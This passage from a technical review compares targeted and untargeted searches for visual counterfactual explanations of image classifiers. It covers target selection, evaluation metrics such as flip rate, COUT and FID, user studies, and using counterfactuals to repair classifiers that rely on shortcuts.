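| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet (100 classes tried) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's untargeted search changed the images more than the targeted attack did, even when the attack aimed for the hardest class. Much of this difference probably comes from computation, since DeepFool takes a few steps and the targeted attack takes thousands.

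Repeating an untargeted search from several random starting points helps, but *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends giving each start its own target class. In one small constructed example, an ordinary attack with two starts succeeded 75% of the time, while an attack with a different target for each start always succeeded.

### What an open destination shows

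If the search works well, the image ends in the class that the classifier most easily confuses with $c$ for this image. The user may not have thought of that class. In a targeted search, the user has to guess it or choose a target for another reason.

The class most easily confused with the original may also be trivially different from it. ImageNet, for example, has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses". Users can learn something about the labels from a counterfactual that moves a photograph from one to the other, but little about which features the classifier uses to recognize sunglasses. Sibling classes, such as two breeds of dog, cause a milder form of this problem.

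Kurakin and colleagues thought untargeted attacks were sufficient for datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes that differ clearly from one another. For ImageNet, they proposed targeting the least likely class instead. That class is a poor default for an explanation, because few people wonder why an image of a dog wasn't classified as an aeroplane.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured how often images end in a related class. They took 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly, perturbed them to fool one classifier, and tested the results on the others. Each attack aimed for a chosen class on the first classifier, but images that fooled a second classifier rarely ended in that class, so their new class was usually one that nobody chose. The last column of the table shows how often an image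 would stay in its group of related classes if its new class were picked at random.

| Group | Classes in the group | New class in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Overall, 60% of the images ended in a class that the second classifier had ranked second or third for the original photograph, and 71% ended in one it had ranked second to fifth. (The second figure would be 75% using the count in the paper's text.) A direct untargeted search could give different percentages, because these perturbations were fairly large and came from another network. But the pattern fits Shamsabadi and colleagues' result that an untargeted attack left most ImageNet photographs in their original group.

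A counterfactual that ends in a sibling class can help someone compare two breeds, but it won't explain why the model classified the image as a dog at all, because both classes share almost everything that makes an animal look like a dog.

### Choosing a target automatically

Many methods, including the recent one by Sevellec and colleagues, have the user choose the target class. If the prediction is wrong, the correct class is a natural choice, as in Vermeire and Martens's SEDC-T. For other images, a program can choose the target.

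Choosing the runner-up as the target takes the least computation, because the classifier has already ranked the classes. But the runner-up isn't always the nearest class, as the linear example shows. It may also be a near-synonym of the original class, and fixing it as the target doesn't make the explanation any more informative.

Trying every target and keeping the closest result avoids relying on the ranking, but it is slow. In *CoLa-DCE*, Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024) needed about 16 hours to edit 1,000 ImageNet photographs toward one target each, using a diffusion model on one graphics card. At that speed, trying all 999 targets for one photograph would also take about 16 hours. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* suggests trying only the classes that the classifier ranks highest. Trying five would take about five minutes per photograph. This would find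 "airliner" in the linear example, but it would miss a low-ranked class whose gap closes very quickly. Even a complete search can return the wrong class if some of the targeted searches get stuck, and the closest class can still be a near-synonym.

A label hierarchy such as WordNet gives a target without running the classifier, but it contains no information about the classifier or the photograph. Two classes can be neighbours in WordNet because their names have related meanings, even if the classifier separates them easily. If the program always takes the nearest neighbour, every photograph of a cheetah gets the same target, whether the animal is running across grass or lying in a tree. Many datasets also have no hierarchy.

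### The nearest image with a different prediction

Motzkus and colleagues look for the target among real photographs. Their method, CoLa-DCE, chooses it as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a large set of reference images and store each image's features from one of its layers.
2. Calculate the same features for the new photograph.
3. Find the reference image with the closest features among those that have a different prediction.
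4. Use the class predicted for that image as the target.

If $\kappa(x)$ stands for the features, the target is

$$t = C\Bigl(\arg\min_{x' :\, C(x') \neq c} d\bigl(\kappa(x'), \kappa(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $x'$ ranges over the reference images. Such an image is often called a nearest unlike neighbour. In *DisCERN* (2021), a method for tabular data, it supplies the values for the counterfactual itself. CoLa-DCE takes only the class from it. The idea resembles prototype guidance, but it uses the classifier's own features and a single real image in place of an average.

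*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) points out that crossing the nearest boundary can lead to a region with few examples of the new class, where an image may have the new label without looking much like that class. Using real images also helps with this problem, since with CoLa-DCE at least one image that the classifier assigns to the target has similar features.

Motzkus and colleagues tried two kinds of features, activations, which are the outputs of the chosen layer, and attributions, which measure how much each of those outputs contributed to the prediction. They made all the edits with Schrodi and colleagues' diffusion method and varied only how they chose the target. Each cell gives the share of images that reached their target, followed by the FID between the original and edited images.

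| Classifier | Neighbour in WordNet | Nearest image by activations | Nearest image by attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.1% / 55.5 | 93.6% / 59.1 | 95.6% / 45.6 |
| ResNet18 | 84.6% / 55.9 | 96.0% / 57.5 | 95.7% / 46.3 |
| ViT | 83.3% / 59.5 | 91.3% / 53.8 | 91.7% / 53.2 |

Activations and attributions both gave targets that were easier to reach than those from WordNet. However, some of the targets from activations had no meaningful connection to the original class, which may explain the higher FID for two of the classifiers. Attributions seem to be the better choice.

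The edits didn't become smaller in pixel distance. The $L_1$ distance hardly changed for VGG16 and ResNet18, and it rose by about 12% for ViT. The comparison also leaves out the runner-up class, which can be found without reference images, so it's unclear whether looking up the nearest image is worth the extra computation. That computation is modest because the program calculates the reference features only once. A class can become the target only if the classifier predicts it for at least one reference image.

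The rest of CoLa-DCE depends on the target too. The method selects the channels in a layer that have the largest gradients towards the target, treats each channel as a concept, and uses only these channels to guide the edit. With 20 channels, 82% to 85% of the images reached their target. In one example, VGG16 had mistaken a brambling for a junco, another bird. The explanation for the correct class showed that the image lacked an orange chest and a blue-grey head. An untargeted search would have to select the channels by their effect on $p_c$ and might then combine features of several birds.

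### What happens with a poor target

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of target matters. They used DVCE, the diffusion method that also follows a robust classifier, with six original classes (cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito) and eleven targets from the DVCE paper. This gave 66 pairs of classes and, with 50 photographs of each original class, 3,300 edited images for every classifier.

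The DVCE paper had used WordNet to choose one "ideal" target for each original class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato. The other ten targets counted as poor choices. The table shows how often the edited image reached its target, and how often a second classifier also assigned it to that target. The second classifier was ConvNeXt, or Swin for images made with ConvNeXt.

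| Classifier | Reached target: ideal | Reached target: other | Second classifier agreed: ideal | Second classifier agreed: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 68% | 69% | 45% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 96% | 38% | 22% |
| UNet | 99% | 90% | 57% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 72% | 54% | 23% |
| Swin | 90% | 55% | 64% | 30% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 53% | 8% | 3% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 0% | 17% | 5% |

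A poor target class can cause two kinds of failure. With Swin, almost half of the images never reached the target class. With AlexNet, nearly all did, but the second classifier usually assigned them to a different class, which suggests that many of these images were adversarial examples. The images also changed more and looked less realistic on average.

The drop may understate the effect of a remote target, because the "other" targets include some close ones, such as tiger for cheetah. Two of the 66 pairs also have the same class on both sides, since "alp" and "burrito" appear in both lists.

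Even with the ideal targets, only 45% of SimCLR's images reached their target class, yet almost none kept the original class, so more than half must have ended in a third class. These images would count as successes in an untargeted test, as long as SimCLR labelled the originals correctly.

Another risk of fixing a target is that an edited image can resemble the target even if the classifier being explained contributed little to the edit. The network with random weights had learned nothing about the classes, but ConvNeXt still assigned 17% of its images to the ideal target. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the robust classifier, which supplied most of the meaningful changes.

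These results are good evidence against choosing a target carelessly. They don't show that an untargeted search would work better, because every search had a target. If an untargeted search ended in classes like the ideal ones, it might have similar problems, since the second classifier often disagreed there too.

Väth and colleagues call the ideal pairs "rather arbitrary" and note that users may need other pairs. A doctor who wants to rule out a particular disease has to set that disease as the target class, even if another disease is closer to the image.

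### Ruling out some classes

A user who wants to avoid near-synonyms doesn't have to fix a single target. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* describes a more flexible search that gives every class a cost, $L$, and minimises

$$d(x, x') + L\bigl(C(x')\bigr)$$

If every cost is either zero or infinite, this includes the untargeted and targeted searches as special cases.

Penalties between these extremes make a class less likely to be chosen without excluding it. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "malamute", and the smallest changes that would make the label "husky", "wolf" or "tabby cat" have sizes 0.5, 0.9 and 3. An ordinary untargeted search returns the husky. Adding a penalty of 1 for every other breed of dog makes the totals 1.5, 0.9 and 3, so the search returns the wolf. If the wolf were at a distance of 2, the search would still return the husky, because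 its total of 1.5 would be the lowest.

For a decision tree, a program can find the exact answer by checking every leaf. For an image classifier, it would need a separate search for each class. It takes less computation to treat all the dog breeds as one group, as in Shamsabadi and colleagues' loss, and to stop only when the predicted class isn't a dog. Someone still has to decide which classes belong together, but only once for the whole dataset, instead of choosing a target for every photograph.

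## How good the explanations are, and how this is measured

Most papers judge the quality of counterfactual explanations with numerical scores. A few test the images on people or use them to repair a faulty classifier. Several of the scores are defined in terms of a target class, so they have to be adapted for untargeted searches.

### Flip rate and fall in confidence

The flip rate is the fraction of images tried whose prediction the edit changed. A targeted test counts only images that end in the target class $t$, while an untargeted test counts all those that leave the original class $c$. Sevellec and colleagues call the targeted rate "conditional validity". They also show images partway through the change, with an orange frame around any that the classifier assigns to neither $c$ nor $t$, which an untargeted test would count as successes.

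The flip rate doesn't show how far the confidence fell. The simplest measure of that is $p_c(x) - p_c(x')$, which needs no target. It gives the same score to a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.20, although the first edit can't have changed the label and the second probably has. On the log-odds scale the falls are 2.7 and 1.8, so the edit that didn't change the label scores higher, and neither scale can replace the flip rate. Averages also hide differences between images. An average fall of 0.45 may come from a fall of 0.9 in half the images and none in the rest.

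### Following the confidence as the edit goes in

COUT, short for "counterfactual transition", tracks the classifier's output while the edit enters the image piece by piece:

1. Rank the pixels by how much the edit changed them.
2. Copy the edited pixels into the original in that order, in $T$ equal portions. This gives a series of images from $x^{(0)} = x$ to $x^{(T)} = x'$.
3. Run the classifier on every image in the series.
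4. Average the probability of the target over the series, and subtract the average probability of the original class.

The first and last images count half in each average:

$$\mathrm{COUT} = \bar p_t - \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{p_k(x^{(0)})}{2} + \sum_{s=1}^{T-1} p_k(x^{(s)}) + \frac{p_k(x^{(T)})}{2}\right]$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is high if changing the first few pixels raises the target class $t$ and lowers the original class $c$, so it favours concentrated edits. It also favours edits that go well beyond the decision boundary. An edit that stops as soon as $t$ overtakes $c$ usually has a negative score, because $c$ was ahead at almost every earlier step. The nearest counterfactual can therefore score worse than one that changes the image more than necessary.

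An untargeted search has no $p_t$ to put in the formula. The version below is a new proposal, not taken from the literature, and it is untested. It uses the strongest class other than $c$ at each step:

$$\mathrm{COUT}_{\text{any}} = \overline{\max_{j \neq c} p_j} \;-\; \bar p_c$$

A step adds to this score exactly when the prediction has changed. With two classes, the formula gives the ordinary COUT. Here is an invented edit to the warplane photograph, inserted in four portions:

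| Share of pixels inserted | Warplane ($c$) | Wing | Airliner | Missile | Strongest other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.048 | 0.390 |

The untargeted score is 0.05, while the ordinary COUT for "airliner", the final class, is −0.04. They differ because "wing" had a higher probability than "airliner" for the first half of the series, so reporting both scores would show readers whether the edit moved directly toward its final class. Replacing $p_t$ with $1 - p_c$ gives 0.31 here, but this would reward an edit for spreading probability over many classes without changing the label.

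The untargeted score is never lower than the ordinary COUT for the same edit, whatever the target. Comparing one method's untargeted score with another's ordinary COUT would therefore unfairly favour the first method.

The deletion and insertion curves that Elliott and colleagues used for heatmaps need no target, because they track only the score of $c$. But they test a ranking of pixels, so applying them to a counterfactual image requires reducing the edit to the size of the change at each pixel, which discards what the edit put there. An edit that paints stripes and one that adds noise of the same strength in the same places would get identical curves. COUT avoids this by inserting the edited pixels themselves, although the partly edited images mix original and edited pixels in ways the classifier may handle oddly.

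### Distance and realism

Pixel distances and LPIPS compare the edited image only with the original, so they work without a target. Their averages can mislead, however, when two methods succeed on different images. Suppose method A changes the label of 40 easy photographs out of 100, at a distance of 1 each. Method B does the same for those 40 and also succeeds on the other 60, at a distance of 3 each. Averaged over each method's successes, the distance is 1 for A and 2.2 for B, so A looks better even though B did at least as well on every photograph. An untargeted search often succeeds where a search for a particular class fails, so a comparison of the two should use only the images on which both succeeded.

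FID compares the extracted features of two sets of images by their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

The meaning of a low value depends on the second set. If that set contains the original photographs, a low value means that little changed, and returning every photograph untouched gives a perfect 0. If it contains other real photographs, a low value suggests realism. Sevellec and colleagues calculate one FID against real images of the target class, as a measure of realism, and one against the source class, as a measure of closeness. They warn that an edit that never leaves the source class gets a good source score for that reason alone. Their own tests on CIFAR-10 contain a clear case:

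| Version of CounterFlow | Reached the target | FID to target class | FID to source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| Without the classification loss | 68.9% | 67.6 | 112.9 |
| Without the class inputs | 8.6% | 121.7 | 83.2 |

The version that fails on more than 90% of images has by far the best source score, so anyone who looked only at the last column would choose it.

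The target score can also understate how good the explanations are. When Sevellec and colleagues explained an adversarially robust classifier instead, only 83.5% of the images reached their target, yet the FID to the target class improved to 55.7. The failed edits can only have made that FID worse, so the successful ones probably looked even more like the target class. For handwritten digits, the FID features come from the same classifier that the method explains, so an edit that fools this classifier could also get a good FID.

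In an untargeted test, a good source score can be uninformative even if every label changes. For example, a husky edited into a malamute stays close to real huskies because the two breeds look alike. The target score has no direct equivalent because there is no target class. One could compare the edited images with real images of whatever class they reached, but the edits may scatter over hundreds of classes. Sevellec and colleagues consider ImageNet's 50 validation images per class too few for a reliable estimate, and an untargeted test might leave only a few edited images in each class. Comparing all the edited images with a mixture of real photographs avoids this problem, but it no longer checks whether an image resembles its new class.

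### Scores for describing the classifier correctly

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, think the field focuses too much on realism and small changes. They prefer a poor image that correctly shows a classifier's reliance on the background to a beautiful one that doesn't. They also doubt that smaller changes are always better. If a face is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes may change the label, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand.

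They start from a 1993 list of requirements for explanations of expert systems, by Swartout and Moore, and turn three of them into measurements:

- Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the classifier really does. To test it, Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also change the second network's prediction. Where they know which of two features dominates the classifier's decisions, they also check that the edits change this feature often enough.
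- Understandability means that few features change. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in, for example, 40 facial attributes, sparsity is 1 minus the average size of the other changes divided by the largest.
- Sufficiency means that the user gets enough different explanations to act on. For two edits of the same image, diversity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of changes.

Sparsity depends on the relative sizes of the changes in an edit, so an edit can score well even if its changes are too small to see. For example, an edit that changes four attributes by 4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 has a sparsity of 0.95. If all four changes were a hundred times smaller, nobody could see them, but the sparsity would still be 0.95.

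The paper compares ACE, DiME and FastDiME with a new method, SCE ("smooth counterfactual explorer"). Like ACE, SCE searches through a diffusion model. It takes its gradient from a smoother copy of the classifier, undoes unneeded changes at every step, and keeps each new edit from repeating earlier ones. All the tasks have two classes. In some of them, the researchers gave the classifier a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the class in the training data without defining it. For example, they added a copyright tag that tends to appear with smiles. In the synthetic dataset Square, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches the square's.

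Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the share of those flips that the second network confirmed, both in percent:

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100 / 91.0 | 100 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100 |
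| The same, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Square | 3.4 / 100 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100 / 96.1 |
| Tumour in tissue | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100 |

Neither the share of predictions changed nor the share of those changes confirmed is enough alone. ACE has a perfect confirmation rate on Square, but it changed only 3.4% of the predictions. DiME changed 88.5% of the ResNet-18 predictions in the copyright task, but the second network confirmed only about one in eight of those changes. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all images with a confirmed change. By that measure, SCE is best on five of the six tasks, with 89% for blond hair compared with 59% for DiME. It is worst on plain smiling, with 75% compared with 97% for ACE.

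SCE probably has an advantage in this test because the judge resembles the copy it follows, as in Zeid and Bender's later comparison.

SCE also had the highest diversity on all six tasks, as expected, because the other three methods can only vary their explanations by restarting with a different random seed. On the smiling task, one SCE edit changed the classifier's prediction from smiling to not smiling by covering the smile with heavy makeup, and another did so by outlining the face in black. The second edit left the smile unchanged, so the classifier must respond to something besides the mouth.

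Bender and colleagues then switched off SCE's parts one at a time on Square:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Confirmed flips | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8% | 74.8% |
| Without the restoring of unneeded changes | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7% | 6.5% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 37.0% |
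| Without the rule against repeats | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 7.4% |

Without smoothing, the search almost never changes the prediction. Bender and colleagues think that, on Square, methods without it get stuck in flat regions or local minima of the classifier's output. Such methods don't always fail, because ACE has no smoothing and still changed 99% of the predictions for smiling. The perfect sparsity score in the row is also misleading, because it comes from the 2% of images whose prediction changed.

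With many classes, "confirmed" can mean several things. Suppose the classifier's prediction changes from "warplane" to "wing", and the second network's from "warplane" to "airliner". Both have left the original class $c$, but they disagree about the new one. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a formula that requires both networks to output the target class, so an untargeted test can't use it directly. Such a test could require only that both networks leave $c$, or also that they agree on the new class. The stricter rule is better if the explanation names the class it reached.

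### What people learn from the images

All these scores come from networks, but Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tested whether counterfactuals help people learn to tell birds apart. Their method is targeted. It takes the classifier's features for a photograph, arranged in a 7 by 7 grid, and replaces cells with ones from a photograph of the target species. At each step it tries every replacement and keeps the one that most raises the target's log-probability, until the target is more probable than the original class.

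The classifier distinguished 200 bird species. Changing its prediction took an average of 7.4 replacements for a random target species and 5.3 for a similar-looking one. Goyal and colleagues also checked which cell the method replaced first. It chose the same cell 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the same target species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the target species. The target therefore affects which part of the bird the explanation points to, as well as what the edit puts there.

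In the teaching study, 26 graduate students in machine learning each took part in about six sessions. Each session covered two bird species and used nine training images and five test images. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the counterfactual regions in both birds, another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. Nobody saw explanations during the test. The average test scores were 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% with neither.

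The evidence is weak. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over heatmaps only at 51%, both below the usual 95%. In a smaller study, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. Both studies measured how well people learned about birds, not how well they understood the classifier. The target was also obvious, because the learner had just confused two particular species. An untargeted explanation might have pointed to a third species outside the lesson.

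Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, come closer to the untargeted idea of lowering the confidence. Their edits have to change the confidence without changing the label. They used tabular data, not images. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other whether an employee will leave a company. In one example, the model is 91.5% confident that a divorced or widowed service worker earns less than $50,000. If the person were married, the confidence would be 43.6%, with the same prediction. (Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the two classes' probabilities, which is why it can be below 50%.)

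Each of the two studies had 90 participants in three equal groups. One group saw such examples in a table, one saw a graph of how the confidence varies with a single feature, and one saw no explanation. Participants then said which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information" scored zero. In both studies, the groups with explanations did significantly better and reported more trust in the model. Tables and graphs worked equally well for understanding.

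These results support explanations that lower the model's confidence without changing the predicted class, at least for data with named features. The comparison was with no explanation, so another kind of explanation might have helped as much. Greater trust is also a benefit only if the model is reliable. Photographs are harder to explain this way because viewers first have to work out what the edit changed, whereas the features in a table are already named.

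### Repairing a classifier that relies on a shortcut

If a counterfactual shows what a classifier relies on, it should help to correct the classifier when it relies on the wrong thing. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, put this into practice. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people.) The procedure is as follows:

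1. Make a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher whether the edit changed the feature that really defines the class.
3. If it changed only something else, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

In one of the datasets, the classifier has to label images of follicles in rat ovaries as "primordial" or "growing". The layers of cells around the egg define the class, but growing follicles are also usually larger. The counterfactuals initially changed the size of the follicle, but after the repair they changed the cells.

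To measure the effect, Bender and colleagues divided the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the shortcut feature was present, and averaged the accuracy over the groups. The table also gives the best result among five other repair methods.

| Dataset | Before | Best other method | Repair with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling with copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
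| Blond hair | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in tissue | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods had perfect labels for the shortcut, which their own didn't need. But in most experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, and someone who had such a network could use it instead of the faulty one. A human teacher is more realistic, and also improved the classifier in a test on Square. With a teacher who answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the extra images alone don't explain the improvement.

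The improvement also depends on the method that produces the counterfactuals. With ACE, the accuracy for smiling rose to 79.4%, almost the same as with SCE, but the results for Square and tumours didn't improve. DiME lowered the tumour classifier's accuracy to 48.4%.

All the tasks have two classes, so the procedure never had to choose a target. It probably wouldn't need one with more classes either, because the classifier learns only from images in which the real object stayed the same, and these keep their original label whatever the new prediction is. However, an untargeted search could miss some shortcuts, such as the watermark in the apple photographs.

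*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up that makes the edits much faster. It describes an image by the features of a large pretrained network and splits these features into directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. An edit moves the image as far along one direction as real images extend, and a diffusion model generates the result. The method requires no gradients and made about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

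The method can also search for the shortcut. It tries many directions and ranks them by how often the edited image changes the real classifier's prediction. In a test with a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers had planted a shortcut by filtering the training images so that water jets indicated the class. A linear approximation of the classifier suggested 444 label changes for the water jet and 309 for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire". After the method generated the images, ran the real classifier and checked that the images had moved in the intended direction, 92 and 4 changes remained, so the approximation had greatly overstated the effect of the second direction.

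Removing the shortcuts raised the average group accuracy on all four tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images of overlapping numbers | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | 57% | 64% |
| Freight car or passenger car | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | 95.5% | 98.1% |

In the railway car task, the shortcut was a view down the tracks, which nobody had deliberately planted in the data. The improvement rests on very few images, because the original classifier had mislabelled only two of the 45 test images with tracks. The paper's first author acted as the teacher for both the railway car and boat tasks.

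Bender and colleagues now put less weight on the earlier scores. A meaningless pattern that fools the classifier may also fool the second network, so it can get a high confirmation rate. They prefer a measure they call Gain, the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

$$\mathrm{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

A meaningless pattern would teach the classifier nothing, so it should produce no Gain. That is a good argument, but the published values vary a lot. Three papers from the same group report these Gains for Square, in percent:

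| Paper | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 paper on desiderata | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Bender and Morik, 2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 88.8 |
| The October 2026 follow-up | 38.8 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 90.6 |

Only SCE's result is stable. In the newest paper, DiME has a Gain of 69.1% even though only 8% of its edits produced a confirmed flip, so a few useful images may be enough for a repair. Gain also depends on the teacher and the retraining, and it is weak evidence of whether a single explanation is clear to the person who receives it.

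Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to keep shortcuts out of the counterfactual by penalising changes to features that merely accompany the class. If a classifier tells "stop" from "go", for example, they prefer to change the content of the traffic sign rather than its shape. They accept that a classifier may use such features but think that changing them rarely gives a meaningful explanation. However, someone who wants to repair a classifier needs to look for those changes. If the classifier did rely on the shape, the penalty would tend to hide this, and the edits might look more sensible as a result.

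### Comparing the two searches

None of the studies described so far compares the same generative method with and without a target on one classifier with many classes. DiME or ACE would need only a second loss for this test. One could run both versions on the same photographs with the same diffusion model, and add targeted searches for the five highest-ranked classes. Targeted and untargeted searches should stop when the new class leads all others by the same margin, so that neither gets credit for barely changing the label. A second classifier could check the new classes, and people who don't know which search made an image could describe what changed.

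Until someone does this, the case for or against a target has to combine different kinds of evidence. In the table, "measured" means an experimental result, "derived" means a consequence of the definitions, and "argued" means a plausible claim that hasn't been tested directly. The measurements come from different methods and datasets, so the two columns aren't a controlled comparison.

| | Without a target | With a fixed target |
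|---|---|---|
| Distance | Derived: an exact search never needs a larger change than it would for a chosen class. Measured: the fast search DeepFool needed 0.85 on CIFAR-10. | Measured: a slower attack needed 0.17 for the closest class and 0.51 for the hardest. Measured: the bird classifier needed 5.3 replaced cells for a similar species and 7.4 for a random one. |
| Specificity | Argued: the edit shows what keeps the prediction at $c$. Measured: 59.5% of ImageNet photographs stayed in their group of related classes in one untargeted attack. | Argued: the edit answers why the prediction is $c$ rather than $t$. Measured: the first cell replaced agreed in only 42% of cases between different targets. |
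| Plausibility | Argued: accepting any new class may let more meaningless edits through. | Measured: a second classifier recognised the target less often when the target was a poor choice. |
| Cost | Derived: one search returns one answer, which may not be the nearest class. | Derived: one search is enough for a known target, but finding the nearest class by trying them all takes $K - 1$. |
| Variety | Argued: repeated searches tend to end in the same few nearby classes. | Derived: changing the target can give up to $K - 1$ different destinations. |
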